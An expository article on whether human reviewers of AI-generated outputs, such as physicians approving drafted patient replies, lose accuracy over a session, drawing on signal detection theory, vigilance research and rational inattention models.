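# Human review of AI outputs under attention and time limits: does accuracy fall over a session?

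## What does it mean for a reviewer's accuracy to fall?

In human review of AI outputs, a person (the reviewer) approves or rejects what an AI system produces, such as a letter or a piece of code, before anyone acts on it. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for this kind of oversight in high-risk settings. A session is a stretch of reviewing without a substantial break, though studies differ on how long a break must be to count as substantial.

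Reviewers have limited attention and usually a queue to get through, so someone who has already judged a hundred outputs may check the next one less carefully. Few studies have tested this directly by recording how many faulty AI outputs people catch early and late in a session. Much of the relevant evidence comes instead from breast screening, inspections, baseball umpiring, data labelling and laboratory tests of attention. Researchers in these fields use "accuracy" to mean different things, so the terms need defining first.

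### The task

Some hospitals use software to draft replies to patients' messages, and a physician decides whether each draft can go out. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of these drafts from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly every draft needed editing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a 103-word draft that mentioned a possible x-ray or physical therapy for a sore elbow and said that no test results were available yet. The physician sent a 59-word reply instead. A sentence like the one about test results can read well even if it is false, so the reviewer has to open the patient's record to check it.

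Physicians can edit AI-written drafts as well as approve or reject them. For counting purposes, a physician who rewrites the sentence containing the error has rejected the draft, and one who sends it with the error intact has approved it. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of review with 20 primary care physicians, who each handled 18 messages with AI-written drafts, 4 of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

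Those percentages cover only the faulty drafts. A physician who rewrote all 18 drafts from scratch would have let no error through, but would have shown no ability to tell good drafts from bad ones.

### Two numbers behind every decision

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, sorts a reviewer's decisions into four types. Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm, and approving one is what the psychological literature calls a "correct rejection". That term is confusing here because the reviewer is approving the output, but it refers to rejecting the idea that a signal, in this case a fault, is present. The hit rate H is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound outputs rejected.

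The theory assumes that each output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound drafts look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The reviewer rejects whatever passes a certain level. Two quantities then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that faulty outputs arouse and the average that sound ones arouse. The criterion, c, is the place where the reviewer draws the line, measured from the midpoint between those averages. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

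d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer with a positive c needs a good deal of evidence before rejecting anything, while one with a negative c rejects readily.

Wixted gives the example of two people who take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, which makes 84% correct overall. For the other, the figures are 98% and 50%, which makes 74% correct overall. The second person seems to have the worse memory, but d′ is about 2 for both, and they differ only in how readily they say "old".

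The formulas rest on the assumption that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for faulty and sound outputs. If it doesn't, d′ can change slightly when only the criterion moves. Wixted recommends the area under the ROC curve (a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate as the criterion varies) as a more robust measure, but it requires the same people to give confidence ratings or apply several criteria, and a log of approvals contains neither kind of data.

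### A session of 200 outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 drafts in each half of a session, and 10 of each 100 are faulty. In the first half, the reviewer catches 8 faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 9 sound ones. In the second half, the reviewer catches 7 and wrongly rejects 5. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a different second half, in which the reviewer also catches 7 faulty drafts but wrongly rejects 14 sound ones.

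| | First half | Second half | Alternative second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults missed | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound drafts wrongly rejected | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Correct decisions | 89 | 92 | 83 |
| Approvals | 83 | 88 | 79 |
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.156 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.54 |
| Criterion c | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

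Between the first and second halves of the original session, the reviewer's correct decisions rise from 89 to 92, so the reviewer becomes more accurate in the ordinary sense. Missed faults also rise, from 2 to 3, but 90 of every 100 drafts are sound, and four fewer false alarms outweigh one more miss in the total. The reviewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell good drafts from bad, is unchanged, but the reviewer has become less willing to reject drafts.

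Whether that counts as a decline depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The second half has one more miss and four fewer false alarms, so it is worse if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That is very likely true for patient messages, since a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a miss can let wrong medical advice reach a patient.

In the alternative second half, the reviewer misses the same 3 faults because sensitivity has dropped, while the criterion has hardly changed. Anyone who recorded only the hit rate could not tell the two versions apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this complaint about much of the laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as time on task grows. Hits fall in both cases, but false alarms rise when people lose sensitivity and fall when they become more reluctant to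 reject. False alarms can therefore separate the two explanations, unless they are close to zero from the start and have no room to fall.

The remedies also differ. A rest might restore lost sensitivity. A reviewer who has become reluctant to reject may instead need better information about how often the AI is wrong, or may be behaving sensibly. In models of rational inattention, people weigh the benefit of better decisions against the effort of paying attention, so checking less can be the right response to a system that rarely errs.

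Approval rates are harder still to interpret. In the example they rise from 83 to 88 because the criterion changes, but they would also rise if the AI improved. If 5 drafts per 100 had faults instead of 10, the reviewer from the first half would approve 86 or 87 while reviewing exactly as before. Without an independent count of faults, it is impossible to tell these cases apart from a record of approvals.

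*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used five language models in place of people to audit recommendations, some of which had planted errors, and varied the detail of the account of how each recommendation had been checked. The models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most affected model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when they came with no account and 96% when the account was long. A report on error detection alone would have missed this increase. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, human experts accepted too much instead. They flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, meaning they could tell errors from correct ratings fairly well, and a c of about 0.7, meaning they leaned towards accepting. Flagging an output did not guarantee that the experts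 acted on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% where it was right.

A reviewer's "accuracy" can rise while more faults get through, so comparing studies of reviewers requires knowing which quantity each one measured.

### Four meanings of time

"Late in the session" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to time on task or time of day. Time on task is how long someone has worked, or how many items they have reviewed, since their last break. Suppose the physician starts on the inbox at 8 a.m. and takes a break from noon to 1 p.m. At 1:05 p.m. she is well into her working day but has been reviewing for only five minutes since the break. Hunger and the body's daily rhythm also vary with time of day. A comparison of morning and afternoon decisions therefore mixes the effects of time of day with those of an unknown amount of time on task.

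Having too little time per item is a separate problem from a decline over the session. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats the monitoring of AI systems as signal detection, lists too little presentation time and deficits of attention as separate obstacles to noticing a problem. A reviewer who gets twenty seconds for a draft that takes three minutes to check will miss faults from the start of the session. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

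Queues make the time spent on each item vary over the day, independently of tiredness. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute on one output delays all the work waiting behind it, so reviewers check fewer outputs closely when the queue is long. If messages pile up towards the evening, the physician will catch fewer faults then, even if she isn't tired.

Tired reviewers may hurry, so fatigue may lower accuracy partly by shortening inspection. A study that statistically holds time per item constant would then remove some of the effect it is meant to measure. It is better to report accuracy both by time per item and by position in the session. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) does this for judges who had to say which of two documents was human, analyzing results by reading time and by early, middle and late thirds of the session.

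Changes over months of experience are separate from changes within a session. Over months, a reviewer learns which faults the system tends to make. The same reviewer may also habituate, which means looking less carefully because of repetition, without any evidence that the system has improved. The system can change too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024, and their use of AI drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined the prompts behind them. That rise had a cause outside the reviewers, and we can't infer from it what happens between the first and the fiftieth draft of a morning.

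### Three traps

Even a study that measures the right quantity against the right clock can give a misleading result. The most common problem is probably the order of cases. People rarely work through a queue at random; the physician may answer the easy messages first and leave the awkward ones for later. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 55% of planted errors four points off on the rating scale and 29% of those two points off. If large errors came early and subtle ones late, the hit rate would nearly halve even if the reviewer hadn't changed. Putting the hard cases first would hide a real decline.

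The measured decline can also be too small because tired reviewers leave. Imagine 20 reviewers who all start with a hit rate of 80%. By the third hour, ten still catch 80% of faults and ten catch only 60%, so the true average is 70%. If eight of the tired reviewers have gone home by then, the remaining twelve average about 77%, and the measured fall is about 3 percentage points instead of 10. Tracking each reviewer separately only partly solves this, because only those who stay can be tracked into the third hour.

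Practice can offset the effect of fatigue on accuracy. In *Perceptual learning of detection of textures in noise*, a laboratory study, people's hit rates for the same faint pattern typically rose over days of testing. Someone new to a reviewing task may also improve with practice during the first hour while growing tired, and the two effects can cancel out, leaving accuracy flat. Flat accuracy is therefore weaker evidence against fatigue among beginners than among people who have done the job for years.

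### What a good test requires

The researchers have to know which outputs are faulty, either because they planted the faults or because independent experts identified them. They also have to mix faulty and sound outputs so that they can compute both H and F. Planted faults should include omissions, which *For the record* describes as particularly hard to spot because the reviewer must notice that something is missing.

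The order of items must be random, or at least balanced across people. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a balanced design. Analysts judged one set of images before a training session and another after it. Some analysts saw the sets in one order and the rest in the other, so differences in difficulty between the sets cancelled out. Sensitivity rose by 0.36 and the criterion barely changed, so the gain is unlikely to reflect a greater willingness to call images AI-generated.

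The experimenter must also decide when reviewers rest. Reviewers who choose their own breaks take them when they feel tired or when the queue is short, and both habits confound the comparison between decisions made before and after a break. Assigning breaks at randomly varied times separates time on task from time of day, because at 3 p.m. some reviewers will have just restarted and others will have been working for two hours. It also helps to expose fatigue that practice has hidden, since reviewers keep what they have learned through a fifteen-minute rest, while their tiredness should at least partly lift. A jump in sensitivity straight after an assigned break is therefore good evidence that reviewers had been tiring before it. Session length should also be fixed in advance, so that nobody leaves early.

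The main difficulty is sample size. To distinguish a hit rate of 80% from one of 70% at 5% significance and 80% power, a study needs roughly 290 judgments of faulty outputs in each half of the session. The simulation by Biro and colleagues produced 40 per half, from 20 physicians who each reviewed 18 drafts, 4 of them faulty. That is already a high proportion of faults. Researchers can plant more, but a reviewer who meets a fault in every fifth draft may stay more alert than one who meets a fault in every hundredth. Keeping faults at 1 in 100 would require about 29,000 judgments per half. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe regulators as caught between simple checklists that may not work and empirical testing that takes a great deal of resources. Tests of decline over a session are probably among the more resource-intensive.

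## What do laboratory studies say about attention over time?

Psychologists have studied sustained attention since the 1940s, mostly with vigilance tasks, in which someone watches a dull display for a rare event. The experimenters control the targets, their order and the breaks, as they would need to in a good test of reviewers. But watching a display is much simpler than checking an AI-written letter, which limits how far the results apply to reviewers.

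### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began to study why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he copied their working conditions in the laboratory. His Clock Test, published in 1948, used a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white surface in equal steps, one every second. The watcher had to report each time it jumped two steps at once, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements, according to Shalev in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

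During a two-hour watch, detections fell by roughly 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that all used about 30 targets an hour. Detections fall from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two.

In most later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15. A study that compared the first two hours of a reviewing shift with the last two could therefore miss most of the change, because it would have happened early in the first period. The steep early drop appears in group averages, however. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow such a smooth curve, so the average is a poor guide to when a particular person will start to miss things.

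Mackworth also tried several ways of keeping performance up. A 30-minute break after the first half hour fully restored detections. In another condition, people watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone call. Detections rose sharply after the only call, at one hour, in which they were encouraged to try harder. In a third, people were told in advance to be on high alert when a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate classify both the break and the telephone call as interruptions, and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

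### What makes the decline steeper

The rarity of targets has a large effect on whether people miss more of them over time. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) had people watch dots move towards an object in the middle of a screen. Most dots turned away in time, and the watcher pressed a button to deflect any that didn't. The display was the same in both conditions, but 50% of the relevant dots were targets in one and 6% in the other. With common targets, people missed 29% in the first two minutes and about 17% later on, presumably because they got better with practice. With rare targets, misses rose from 40% to 76% over about half an hour. The exact figures are uncertain because each block of the rare condition had only two targets per person, but misses clearly fell in one condition and rose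 in the other.

Detection also declines faster when targets are faint. Karimi-Rouzbahani and colleagues cite an experiment in which detection fell over ten minutes from 97% to 93% for high-contrast targets and from 95% to 83% for low-contrast ones.

The effect of speed depends on whether the task requires people to remember a standard. In Parasuraman's 1979 experiments, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In one task, every sound was a burst of noise and the target was a burst with a tone inside it, so listeners could judge each sound on its own. In the other, every sound was a tone and the target was slightly louder, so listeners had to remember how loud the ordinary tone was. Hits and false alarms fell over time in both tasks at both speeds, but sensitivity fell only when the sounds came fast and listeners had to remember the ordinary tone.

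In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many outside Parasuraman's combination. When watchers had to compare each item with a remembered standard, a faster pace made the fall much larger for tones and flashes but slightly smaller for digits and letters. So slowing a task down doesn't always protect sensitivity, and the exception is the kind of task most like checking text against something read earlier.

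### Lost sensitivity or a stricter criterion?

Researchers have disputed since 1963 whether people lose sensitivity during a watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers become more reluctant to report a target, which is a shift of criterion, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a fall in sensitivity. By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, had reviewed several dozen studies. Klein and Feltmate quote his conclusion that a stricter criterion was the consistent result and often explained the whole decline. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. The 1995 meta-analysis then shifted opinion back towards a loss of sensitivity.

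A loss of sensitivity is hard to establish partly because many vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms. Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 80% in the first half of a session to 60% in the second, with no false alarms among 100 non-targets in either half. The formula for d′, the measure of sensitivity, can't use a rate of zero, so the researcher enters a small number, say 0.5%, for both halves. Then d′ falls from 3.42 to 2.83, and the watcher seems to have lost sensitivity. But the same record could come from a watcher whose sensitivity never changed and whose true false-alarm rate fell from 0.5% to under 0.1%, a difference too small to detect with 100 non-targets.

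Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 and tested it experimentally. People watched a series of words and responded whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, some named animals without four legs, which are easier to mistake for targets and so produce more false alarms. When the researchers counted responses to all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they counted only responses to the animal words, sensitivity held steady and the criterion still became stricter.

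Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*, replied that these analyses don't capture how bias and sensitivity can change. Klein and Feltmate also think that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier literature, and that rejecting sensitivity loss altogether is unwarranted. But they accept that a low false-alarm rate can make sensitivity appear to fall. In one large data set, the apparent loss occurred only among people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

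Skinner and Giesbrecht propose the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task to get around this problem. Participants watch a series of images and respond only to those that stay on the screen slightly longer than usual. Typically, nine in ten images last 800 milliseconds and the rest last 1,120. Detection starts to fall within three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decline several times in one sitting and pool the results. The standard version still yields few false alarms, so they suggest making people more willing to respond from the start by changing the share of targets, the instructions or the rewards.

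Their paper is a proposal with no new data, but their laboratory has since presented two experiments at conferences, with different results. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) gave 56 people versions of the task with 10%, 15% and 20% targets. Over time, detection and sensitivity fell and the criterion became stricter. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people judge every image as short or long, instead of responding only to the long ones. Hits and false alarms fell and the criterion again became stricter, but sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly.

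One possible reason for the difference is that the earlier experiment couldn't distinguish people who had stopped paying attention from people who had decided that the image was short, since neither responded. Such lapses can look like a loss of sensitivity. If a watcher catches 80% of targets and gives false alarms on 10% of non-targets while attending, but stops attending for a fifth of the time, the overall rates become 64% and 8%. d′ then falls from 2.12 to 1.76 and c rises from 0.22 to 0.52, even though the watcher's performance while attending hasn't changed. Requiring an answer to every image reveals some of these lapses. People failed to answer more often as time went on, but this didn't account for the stricter criterion.

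The later experiment also showed each image for about twice as long, which made the task slower. The non-significant result does not show that sensitivity was constant, because the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.06 to +0.02 per unit of time. Both reports are conference abstracts, so the contrast between them is weak evidence.

A different method separates lapses more directly. The experimenter varies how obvious the targets are and plots how often people report them at each level. If the criterion becomes stricter, the whole curve shifts towards stronger targets. If sensitivity falls, the curve gets flatter. If people lapse, they miss even the most obvious targets. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes in 2021. Román-Caballero and colleagues then reanalysed data from 553 people on another task in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*,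 and attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, which covers two online experiments with 102 and 192 people, does not mention sensitivity in its title either.

The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong and the evidence for lapses is fairly good, but it is unclear how often sensitivity also falls. The same method could work for reviewers. If they miss obvious planted faults late in a session, they have probably stopped reading closely. A stricter criterion or lower sensitivity is more likely if they miss only the doubtful ones, and their false alarms should help distinguish the two.

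### Why do people start to miss things?

A stricter criterion need not result from tiredness. Craig argued in 1978, from an analysis of 30 studies, that people begin a watch expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are, until the number of reports roughly matches the number of targets. A reviewer new to an AI system could do the same in the first half hour. But something else was probably also involved in Mackworth's experiment, because half an hour's rest restored performance so fully, even though people should still have remembered how rare the jumps were.

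The traditional explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can replace it. If so, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline. Some experiments have found this, and Hemmerich and colleagues report that lack of sleep seems to make the effect worse. But the simple form of the theory doesn't easily explain the telephone call. Mackworth's watchers had been working for an hour without rest, and if their attention had run out, a message shouldn't have restored it.

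Boredom theories predict nearly the opposite. If people's minds wander because the task is too dull, a more demanding or varied task should help. Some experiments support this view. In some, people did worse on an undemanding task than when they had two things to do, and in others they reported more stray thoughts as time went on. The experiment with the moving dots also seems to fit, because people improved when targets were common, even though they had more to do. The resource theory could still explain that result if waiting for rare targets is what tires people.

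Both may be right, and people may do best at some intermediate level of difficulty. One study found a marked decline under low and high load and none in between, but Hemmerich and colleagues note that this result doesn't always replicate.

According to opportunity-cost theories, people's capacity stays the same throughout a task, but they keep weighing, often without noticing, the benefit of carrying on against the value of doing something else. The longer a dull task lasts, the more attractive the alternatives become. Unlike resource theories, these theories predict that making success more valuable partway through should restore performance without any rest or change in the task, and that the improvement should last as long as the reward does. In practice, rewards have improved performance only briefly. This fits neither a simple resource theory, which predicts less improvement, nor a simple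 opportunity-cost theory, which predicts more. Mackworth's telephone call doesn't show which theory is right either, because it broke the monotony as well as giving people a reason to try harder.

Some researchers have tried to combine the theories. One proposal is that brain cells draw on a reserve of stored sugar when a task seems worth the effort, which would explain why incentives work only briefly. Another is that people keep the same amount of attention but gradually lose control over where it goes. Hemmerich and colleagues say the first idea needs more evidence and the second has not yet been extensively tested. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will be enough, and expect several causes to operate at once, in proportions that vary with the task.

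Hancock has argued that the decline is largely a product of the laboratory, because experimenters give people a pointless monitoring task that they would never choose to do. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in studies of automated driving and military surveillance. They also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity didn't fall with time, and suggest that the high stakes may have helped. Hancock's argument therefore seems too strong in general, though it may hold for some kinds of skilled work.

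### How similar is reviewing AI outputs?

The table compares a typical vigilance task with the review of AI-written drafts, such as replies to patients.

| | Vigilance task | Review of AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Set by the machine | Set by the reviewer, subject to the queue |
| Time per item | Often a second or two | Seconds to several minutes |
| Target or fault | Usually disappears quickly | Stays on the screen until the reviewer decides |
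| Response | Usually only to targets | To every draft |
| Share of targets or faults | Usually low | Low if the system is good |
| Content | Pointers, tones, flashes, single digits | Text with a meaning |
| Feedback on misses | Up to the experimenter | Often late or absent |

The slow pace of review is probably its most important difference from the laboratory tasks. The 1995 meta-analysis covered tasks with between 5 and 60 events a minute. The clinicians in *For the record* took 4.5 minutes over each AI-drafted note, which is more than twenty times slower than the bottom of that range. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that with brief signals at a slow rate, people become more reluctant to respond but don't lose sensitivity. If that extends to reviewing, tired reviewers should reject fewer drafts, both faulty and sound. That is a long extrapolation, though, and it isn't obvious whether an event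 is a whole draft or a single statement. A draft can contain a dozen statements, and a reviewer who checks each of them makes judgments much faster than one every few minutes.

Reviewers also have the advantage that a false sentence stays in view instead of vanishing after a second. Broadbent found no decline for signals that stay in view, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace. But the sentence stays on the screen only until the reviewer clicks "approve", so a tired reviewer who hurries loses most of this advantage.

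Having to respond to every draft probably protects reviewers less than it seems to. People in the 2026 experiment by Skinner and colleagues had to judge every image, and they still became more reluctant to call one long. Lapses may also be harder to notice in reviewing than in Mackworth's clock task, where someone who stops paying attention stops responding. A reviewer who stops reading can keep approving drafts, and the log will look much the same as before.

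Rare errors are harder for a reviewer to catch. If a system makes one serious error in 100 drafts, those errors are about as rare as Mackworth's double jumps. As the system improves, the reviewer's job becomes more like the laboratory conditions in which detection falls most.

The effect of meaningful content is harder to predict. Real letters are more varied than a moving pointer and have real consequences, so boredom and opportunity-cost theories both suggest a smaller decline. But a physician who reads a patient's record and then checks a draft from memory is comparing text with a remembered standard, much as in the tasks with digits and letters where a slow pace did not prevent the decline. Showing the record and the draft side by side would reduce the load on memory, but some difficulty might remain. Klein and Feltmate suspect that performance in such tasks depends on how similar targets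 are to non-targets, not on memory, and a fluent false sentence looks very much like a fluent true one.

Feedback is one of the more dependable ways to improve performance in the laboratory. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, review studies in which detection improved when people were told their results, and the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. Reviewers of AI outputs are likely to get uneven feedback. A physician who doubts a sound draft and checks the record learns at once that the check was unnecessary, but one who approves a faulty draft may hear about it weeks later or never. Over a long session, this could make reviewers more reluctant to reject anything, even if they aren't tired.

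## How much checking does rational inattention predict?

A reviewer may check drafts less closely because they are tired or bored, or because they have judged that closer checking isn't worth the effort. Economists study this last possibility with models of rational inattention, in which people choose how much to find out before they act. The idea comes from Christopher Sims. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that people can act on only so much information in a given time, just as a telephone line can carry only so much data a second. Many later models replace this limit with a penalty that grows with the attention people use. In both versions, some mistakes result from a sensible choice about what to ignore, and we can calculate how many to expect.

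### A unit of attention

To put a price on attention, the models need a way to measure it. They start from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a draft has probability q of being faulty, the reviewer's uncertainty about it is

U(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.69 nats, when a draft is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and zero when the reviewer is certain.

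Checking reduces uncertainty, and mutual information is the size of the reduction to expect. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, describes it as the expected fall in the entropy of one variable from observing another. Here the two variables are the draft's true condition and the reviewer's decision, so

I = U(q) − [P(approve) × U(share of approved drafts that are faulty) + P(reject) × U(share of rejected drafts that are faulty)]

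Suppose that 30 of 100 drafts are faulty. A reviewer rejects 24 drafts, 21 of which are faulty, and approves the other 76, 9 of which are faulty. Uncertainty about whether a draft is faulty falls from 0.61 nats before the check to about 0.37 afterwards, whether the draft was rejected or approved. The reviewer has therefore acquired roughly a quarter of a nat of information per draft.

The attention cost, λ, is the cost per nat of information. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, justify this measure by imagining someone who asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which has a cost. The entropy cost is proportional to the number of questions that person should expect to ask. A physician checking a draft might ask whether the patient has had an x-ray, then whether the results are back, and so on until she is sure enough to decide.

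### The choice rule

In Matějka and McKay's model, people are free to investigate in any way they like. They choose the strategy that gives the highest expected payoff after subtracting λ times the mutual information. The best strategy leads to choices with an element of chance:

P(action i, given the true state) = Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

Here vᵢ is the payoff of action i in the true state, and Pᵢ is how often the person takes action i, averaged over all possible states. An action that seemed attractive beforehand has a high Pᵢ, so people sometimes take it even when it is wrong. If getting information takes almost no effort, payoffs largely determine the choice and people almost always choose correctly. If it takes a great deal of effort, they follow their prior beliefs. The Pᵢ are part of the solution, because how people choose to investigate also determines how often they take each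 action.

To apply the rule to a reviewer, suppose that a share q of an AI system's drafts are faulty. The reviewer knows q but not which drafts are faulty. Approving a faulty draft costs the reviewer K, rejecting a sound one costs F, and correct decisions cost nothing. (In this section F means this cost, not the false-alarm rate.) Let r be the share of all drafts that the reviewer rejects. The rule then gives the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

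P(reject, given faulty) = r / [r + (1 − r)e^(−K/λ)]

P(reject, given sound) = r e^(−F/λ) / [r e^(−F/λ) + 1 − r]

Only r remains to be found. By another of Matějka and McKay's results, the best r is the one that maximises

q ln[r + (1 − r)e^(−K/λ)] + (1 − q) ln[r e^(−F/λ) + 1 − r]

### When the reviewer approves unread

A reviewer who never rejects anything has r = 0 and has no reason to look at the drafts. To see when that is best, take the slope of the last expression at r = 0:

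q(e^(K/λ) − 1) − (1 − q)(1 − e^(−F/λ))

If the slope is positive, the reviewer gains by starting to reject some drafts. If it is zero or negative, r = 0 is the best choice, because the expression curves downwards and can't rise again further on. Setting the slope to zero and solving for q gives the error rate below which the reviewer approves everything unread:

q* = (1 − e^(−F/λ)) / (e^(K/λ) − e^(−F/λ))

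If K = F = 1 and λ = 0.5, then e^(K/λ) is about 7.39 and e^(−F/λ) is about 0.135, so q* is 0.865/7.254, or about 0.119. If the AI makes errors in fewer than 11.9% of drafts, the reviewer approves them all without checking.

With these costs, the reviewer's best plan amounts to investigating until the chance that the draft is faulty either falls to 11.9%, and then approving it, or rises to 88.1%, and then rejecting it. If the AI has a 10% error rate, that chance is already below the lower limit before the reviewer opens the draft, so the best plan is to approve it without even a quick look.

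At q = 0.3 the reviewer does check. The best r is 0.237, which gives a hit rate of about 70% and a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The average total cost per draft is 0.242, with 0.119 from mistakes and 0.123 from attention. Approving everything unread would raise the total to 0.300. Checking every draft until certain would remove all mistakes, but the attention cost alone would be 0.305, slightly more than the cost of not checking at all. So a reviewer who misses three faults in ten may be keeping the total cost as low as possible.

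### What happens when the AI improves

In the table, K = F = 1 and λ = 0.5, and only the AI's error rate varies. The last two columns use the measures of sensitivity and criterion defined earlier.

| AI's error rate q | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faults missed per 100 drafts | Sound drafts rejected per 100 drafts | Information, nats per draft | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 12% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.33 | 2.4 | 0 |
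| 30% | 70% | 4.0% | 9.1 | 2.8 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 47% | 1.6% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 15% | 24% | 0.6% | 11.4 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

As the AI becomes more reliable, the reviewer checks less and catches a smaller share of the faults. When the AI's fault rate falls from 50% to 15%, the hit rate drops so quickly that the reviewer misses more faults, even though the AI makes fewer. Total mistakes stay at about 12 per 100 drafts because the reviewer also wrongly rejects fewer sound drafts. In this range, a better AI saves the reviewer attention but does not reduce mistakes. Further improvement reduces mistakes only when the fault rate is below 11.9%, where the reviewer has stopped checking. The increase in missed faults and the decrease in wrong rejections balance exactly only if K and F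 are equal, but even when they differ, the reviewer stops checking at q* and misses every fault below that point.

The criterion becomes stricter down the table, which fits Craig's view that people in laboratory vigilance tasks adjust to how rare targets are. Sensitivity (d′) also falls, because the reviewer acquires less information. A fresh reviewer who trusts the AI more would also show a lower d′, so a lower d′ doesn't prove fatigue.

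The predicted amount of checking depends heavily on the stakes and on how much effort attention takes. If the penalty for a missed fault is 2 instead of 1, the threshold for unread approval drops from 11.9% to 1.6%, and the hit rate at q = 0.3 rises from 70% to 96%. If each nat of attention takes twice as much effort, the threshold rises to 27% and the hit rate falls to 16%. Only the ratios K/λ and F/λ matter, so doubling both K and F has the same effect as halving λ. This suggests that reviewers will check more if mistakes matter more or if faults are easier to check for.

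Missed faults also depend on whether the reviewer can tell which drafts are risky. Suppose that 30% of drafts are faulty, and a reliable flag sorts the drafts into two equal piles, with 5% faulty in one and 55% in the other. The reviewer approves the first pile unread and checks the second. Missed faults fall from 9.1 to 5.1 per 100 drafts, while the average attention per draft falls by about a third. In this model, information about where an AI fails can reduce missed faults in a range where a lower error rate would increase them.

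### A price or a fixed capacity?

In Sims's original version, people have a fixed capacity for processing information and can use all of it without penalty. Matějka and McKay describe this as a cost that jumps from zero to infinity at a certain level of information. The two versions can produce identical behaviour in any single problem, because a limit on capacity implies a shadow price, which is how much the person's payoff would rise with one more unit of capacity. This shadow price replaces λ in the choice rule.

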